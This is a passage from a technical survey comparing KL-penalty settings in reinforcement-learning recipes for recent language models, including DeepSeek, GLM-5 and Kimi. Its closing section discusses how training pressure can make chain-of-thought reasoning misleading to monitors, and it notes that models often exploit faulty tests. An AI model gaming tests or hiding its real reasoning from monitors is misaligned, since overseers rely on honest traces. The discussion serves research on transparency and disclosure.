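The table below lists the KL settings that developers have published. Where possible, the values come from the developers' own reports, which for recent models are *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) from Moonshot AI. The rows for InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1 follow Zhang and Ba's descriptions, and the row for Skywork-OR1 follows the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. The settings for Kimi K3 and for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, come from Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. A blank cell means only that the row's source gives no value, and a dash means that the column does not apply.

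| Model | Date | Reward | KL penalty | β | Formula and placement | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Ziegler and colleagues) | 2019 | Human preferences | Yes | Fixed, or adjusted to reach a target KL | K1 in the reward | Fixed |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Human preferences | Yes | | K1 in the reward | |
| DeepSeekMath | 2024 | Learned reward model | Yes | 0.04 | K3 in the loss | Reset each outer round |
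| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Checked answers | Yes | | Token by token in the loss | |
| DAPO | 2025 | Checked answers | No | – | – | – |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | May 2025 | Checked answers | Removed after a trial | – | – | – |
| ProRL 1.5B | 2025 | Checked answers | Yes | 0.0001 | K3 in the loss | Reset when progress stalled |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Checkers and model judges | Depends on the domain | | Corrected K3 in the loss | |
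| GLM-5, reasoning stage | February 2026 | Checkers and model judges | No | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Checkers and model judges | Toward the sampling policy only | | Squared log ratio in the loss | Policy that wrote the batch |
| TMax | June 2026 | | No | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4, specialist models | June 2026 | Checkers and model judges | | | | |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | | No | – | – | – |

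These reports use the symbol β for different quantities, not only the weight of the KL penalty. *GLM-5* drops the KL term and uses β = 2 to limit the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. *Kimi K2.5* uses α and β as clipping limits and calls the penalty's weight τ.

### The pattern over time

According to Lambert, the KL penalty was standard in RLHF, developers of reasoning models often dropped it, and large-scale tool use then brought regularisation back in another form, as a limit on drift from the policy that generated the samples.

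The rows up to 2024 fit this account, since the penalty was used for every model trained on a learned reward. Developers also changed how they set β, replacing Ziegler and colleagues' controller with a small fixed value. The widely used training library TRL has since deleted its version of the controller.

The early reasoning models fit the pattern by date less well, since DAPO and Skywork-OR1 omitted the KL penalty while DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL kept it. DeepSeek used a penalty toward a reference model in DeepSeekMath, in R1 and in at least some domains of V3.2, so the developer seems to matter about as much as the date.

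Most of the 2026 rows support the last part of Lambert's account. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, TMax and Kimi K3 have no penalty toward a frozen reference. Lambert says the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty at all, but the objective in *Kimi K2.5* penalises distance from the sampling policy. The two statements are consistent if "KL penalty" means only a penalty toward a fixed earlier model. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the exception because it has both a penalty toward a reference and a separate limit on drift from the sampling policy.

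Academic researchers still use the older settings. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained tool-using models with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) used 0.04, which it calls GRPO's default. The setting in published code may differ from the one a developer ran. According to Lambert, the open-instruct training code now has a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss, but the OLMo 2 run he shows from the same project used β = 0.

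### Long agent runs

A tool-using agent alternates between writing and reading tool results, sometimes for more than 20 turns. Lambert reports that instability in TMax increased past ten turns and was absent below five. Episodes take so long that developers usually generate them asynchronously, so the samples come from older policies. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights, even with the same weights. These two mismatches can make an update go badly wrong while the policy is still close to its starting point.

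Long responses are also a problem for a penalty summed over the whole response. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens. If the policy wrote a million tokens and differed from the reference by 0.001 nats per token, the KL would be 1,000 nats. With β = 0.04, the penalty would be 40, while the reward for success might be 1. GRPO avoids this by averaging the penalty over the tokens of a response.

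Developers now limit the mismatch directly. GLM-5's training program divides each token's probability in the training software by its probability in the generating software, and ignores the token if the ratio is below 1/2 or above 2. A token with probability 0.30 when generated and 0.10 when rescored has a ratio of 1/3, so it contributes nothing to the update. DeepSeek-V3.2's program drops a whole response if its advantage is negative and the average log ratio of its token probabilities under the sampling and current policies exceeds a threshold. DeepSeek's developers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can destabilise training.

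Lambert also describes DPPO, which replaces the ratio of a token's new and old probabilities with the difference between them. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 but a difference of only 0.0009. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 has a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 0.4, and it changes the model's output far more.

The older KL penalty can evidently still stabilise agent training, but developers have dropped it because they found other ways to do so that lower the reward less. The TMax developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, a very small penalty prevented failure. Citing earlier work, they add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

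### Variants of the penalty

DeepSeek's developers report that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. This is plausible, because a checker of mathematical answers is hard to exploit, whereas a model judges the answers to V3.2's general tasks and is easier to exploit. The developers don't publish the penalty values or the comparisons behind this finding.

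DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies K3 by the ratio between the current and sampling policies, the correction described in the section on estimators, which DeepSeekMath does not apply. According to the V3.2 paper, the uncorrected K3 caused noisy updates that degraded samples and destabilised training. V3.2 also does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a given β has the same weight relative to the reward on easy and hard questions.

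Resetting the reference makes the penalty drop suddenly to zero. A moving average does the same job gradually. Zhang and Ba update the reference's weights after every step by

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{ref}} + (1 - \eta)\, \theta$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and η is slightly below 1. At η = 1 the reference never moves, and at η = 0 it is the policy from one update earlier. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the reference settles 1/(1 − η) updates behind it, or 100 updates at η = 0.99. After 1,000 such updates, the policy is ten times as far from a fixed reference as from the moving one. Since KL grows roughly with the square of a small distance in the weights, the KL from the fixed reference is about 100 times larger.

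Zhang and Ba derive a stability condition for this arrangement under the assumption that the gradient changes slowly:

$$\alpha \beta \lambda_{\max} < 1 + \eta$$

Here α is the learning rate and λ_max is the highest sensitivity of the outputs to a weight change in any direction. Above the limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Between η and the limit, the policy oscillates around the reference but settles.

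On OlympiadBench, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% with Zhang and Ba's method and 50.8% with GRPO. The method also changes the KL estimate, so the moving average may not account for the whole gain. Two earlier methods for preference training, TR-DPO and WARP, had already used a moving-average reference, but they applied the penalty to whole responses instead of single tokens. None of the developers' reports in the table mentions a moving-average reference, so for now it is a research technique.

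Kimi K2.5 has the shortest memory of these variants. Its loss penalises each token by

$$\tau \left(\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right)^2$$

which is 2τ times K2. The penalty starts near zero with every new batch. Take the token from the discussion of clipping, whose probability grows by 20% in each of ten batches, from 0.10 to 0.62. The squared log ratio is 0.033 in every batch. Measured from the original policy, it would be 3.3 by the end. Such a penalty slows the policy down without setting any limit on where it can go.

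*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical basis for this choice of reference. When the sampling policy is the reference, the best next policy is again the reference multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Zhang fits the policy's log ratios to that formula by least squares, directly on the samples. The sampling probabilities enter only through a logarithm, so the method avoids importance weights, which can become very large over long episodes.

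### KL as the main objective

Two of the 2026 recipes use KL heavily in a stage with no task reward. GLM-5 went through separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, and its developers found that successive stages could erode earlier skills. In a final stage, checkpoints from the earlier stages served as teachers. The policy wrote responses to prompts from a teacher's own training set, and each token's advantage was

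$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the token's advantage is +0.69. This is a token-by-token reverse-KL penalty with the reward removed and an earlier checkpoint as the reference. Luo and colleagues object that a penalty on new prompts doesn't necessarily protect old skills, but the prompts here come from the old tasks. *GLM-5* doesn't isolate how much this stage recovered.

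DeepSeek replaced V3.2's mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation of this kind. For V4, the developers first trained separate specialists with GRPO, then trained one student on its own responses to minimise a weighted sum of reverse KLs to more than ten of them:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

They compute each KL divergence over the full vocabulary because they found that estimates from single sampled tokens, as used in GLM-5's final stage, were noisy and often made training unstable.

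The developers say that the student learns from whichever specialist suits the task. The formula alone would produce a compromise between the specialists. If two equally weighted specialists assign a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and only one other token is possible, the optimal student under the formula assigns it 0.75. The choice of prompts or weights presumably limits each specialist to its own subject.

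These stages make the trend harder to summarise, because a developer may omit the KL penalty while the model learns a skill, then use a KL divergence to combine that skill with others. Comparing only the values of β would miss the second step.

### Limits of the evidence from recipes

Recipes differ in many ways at once, so the effect of another change can easily be mistaken for an effect of the KL penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers corrected the KL estimate, filtered out stale responses, and reused several choices from sampling during training. GLM-5's developers removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" but report no comparison with a run that kept it. They also describe a collapse caused by their model's attention, which selects 2,048 earlier positions for each token. When the selection routine could give different results for the same input, performance fell drastically within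 a few training steps and entropy dropped sharply.

On the 2025 AIME, *Kimi K2.5* reports 96.1% for its own model, which was trained without a fixed reference, and 93.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with a penalty in some domains. Both approaches can produce strong models, but the three-point gap doesn't show which is better, because the models also differ in size, data and training time.

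The sample is also small and skewed toward developers who publish. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lambert says Olmo 3 Think has the most comprehensive open documentation of a reasoning model's training, with data and checkpoints for each stage. Outside researchers could repeat the reinforcement learning from one of those checkpoints at several values of β, which would be more informative than adding another recipe to the table.

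### Disclosure and claims about reasoning

Some developers want to be able to claim that they did not optimise a model's chain of thought, because people rely on it to monitor the model. Golechha and colleagues' experiments give a reason to ask about the KL penalty before accepting that claim.

Published reports rarely make clear whether the KL penalty applied to a model's reasoning. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the penalty in the objective covers every token of a response, with no exemption for reasoning, but its strength in each domain is unknown. *DeepSeek-V4* adds only that the settings for its specialists were close to those in earlier work. It is therefore unclear whether the specialist in programming, where models often exploit faulty tests, was trained with a penalty on its reasoning.

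β alone would not be enough, because its effect also depends on the estimator and its placement. A useful disclosure would add those details and the tokens covered, and would give the KL reached on the reasoning and on the output separately.

Kimi K2.5's penalty uses the latest policy as its reference, so it can slow changes in the reasoning without continually pulling the text back to what an older model would have written. It should therefore carry less of this risk, although no one appears to have tested that.

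Distillation needs the same disclosure. The losses in *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* train the student to match its teachers on every token it generates, which would include its reasoning. This trains the chain of thought directly, even when β is zero and there is no grader. The student may well inherit honest reasoning from its teachers, but it may also inherit reasoning that a penalty has already made misleading.

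Many recipes also put explicit pressure on the reasoning. DeepSeek-V4's developers used different length penalties for its different reasoning modes. Moonshot's developers alternated between phases with and without a length limit, which cut the output of an earlier Kimi model by 25–30% and made repeated checking much less common in its chain of thought. For models trained this way, describing the reasoning as "not optimised" can only mean that no reward depended on its content, and a KL penalty toward a fixed reference is a reward that does depend on its content.
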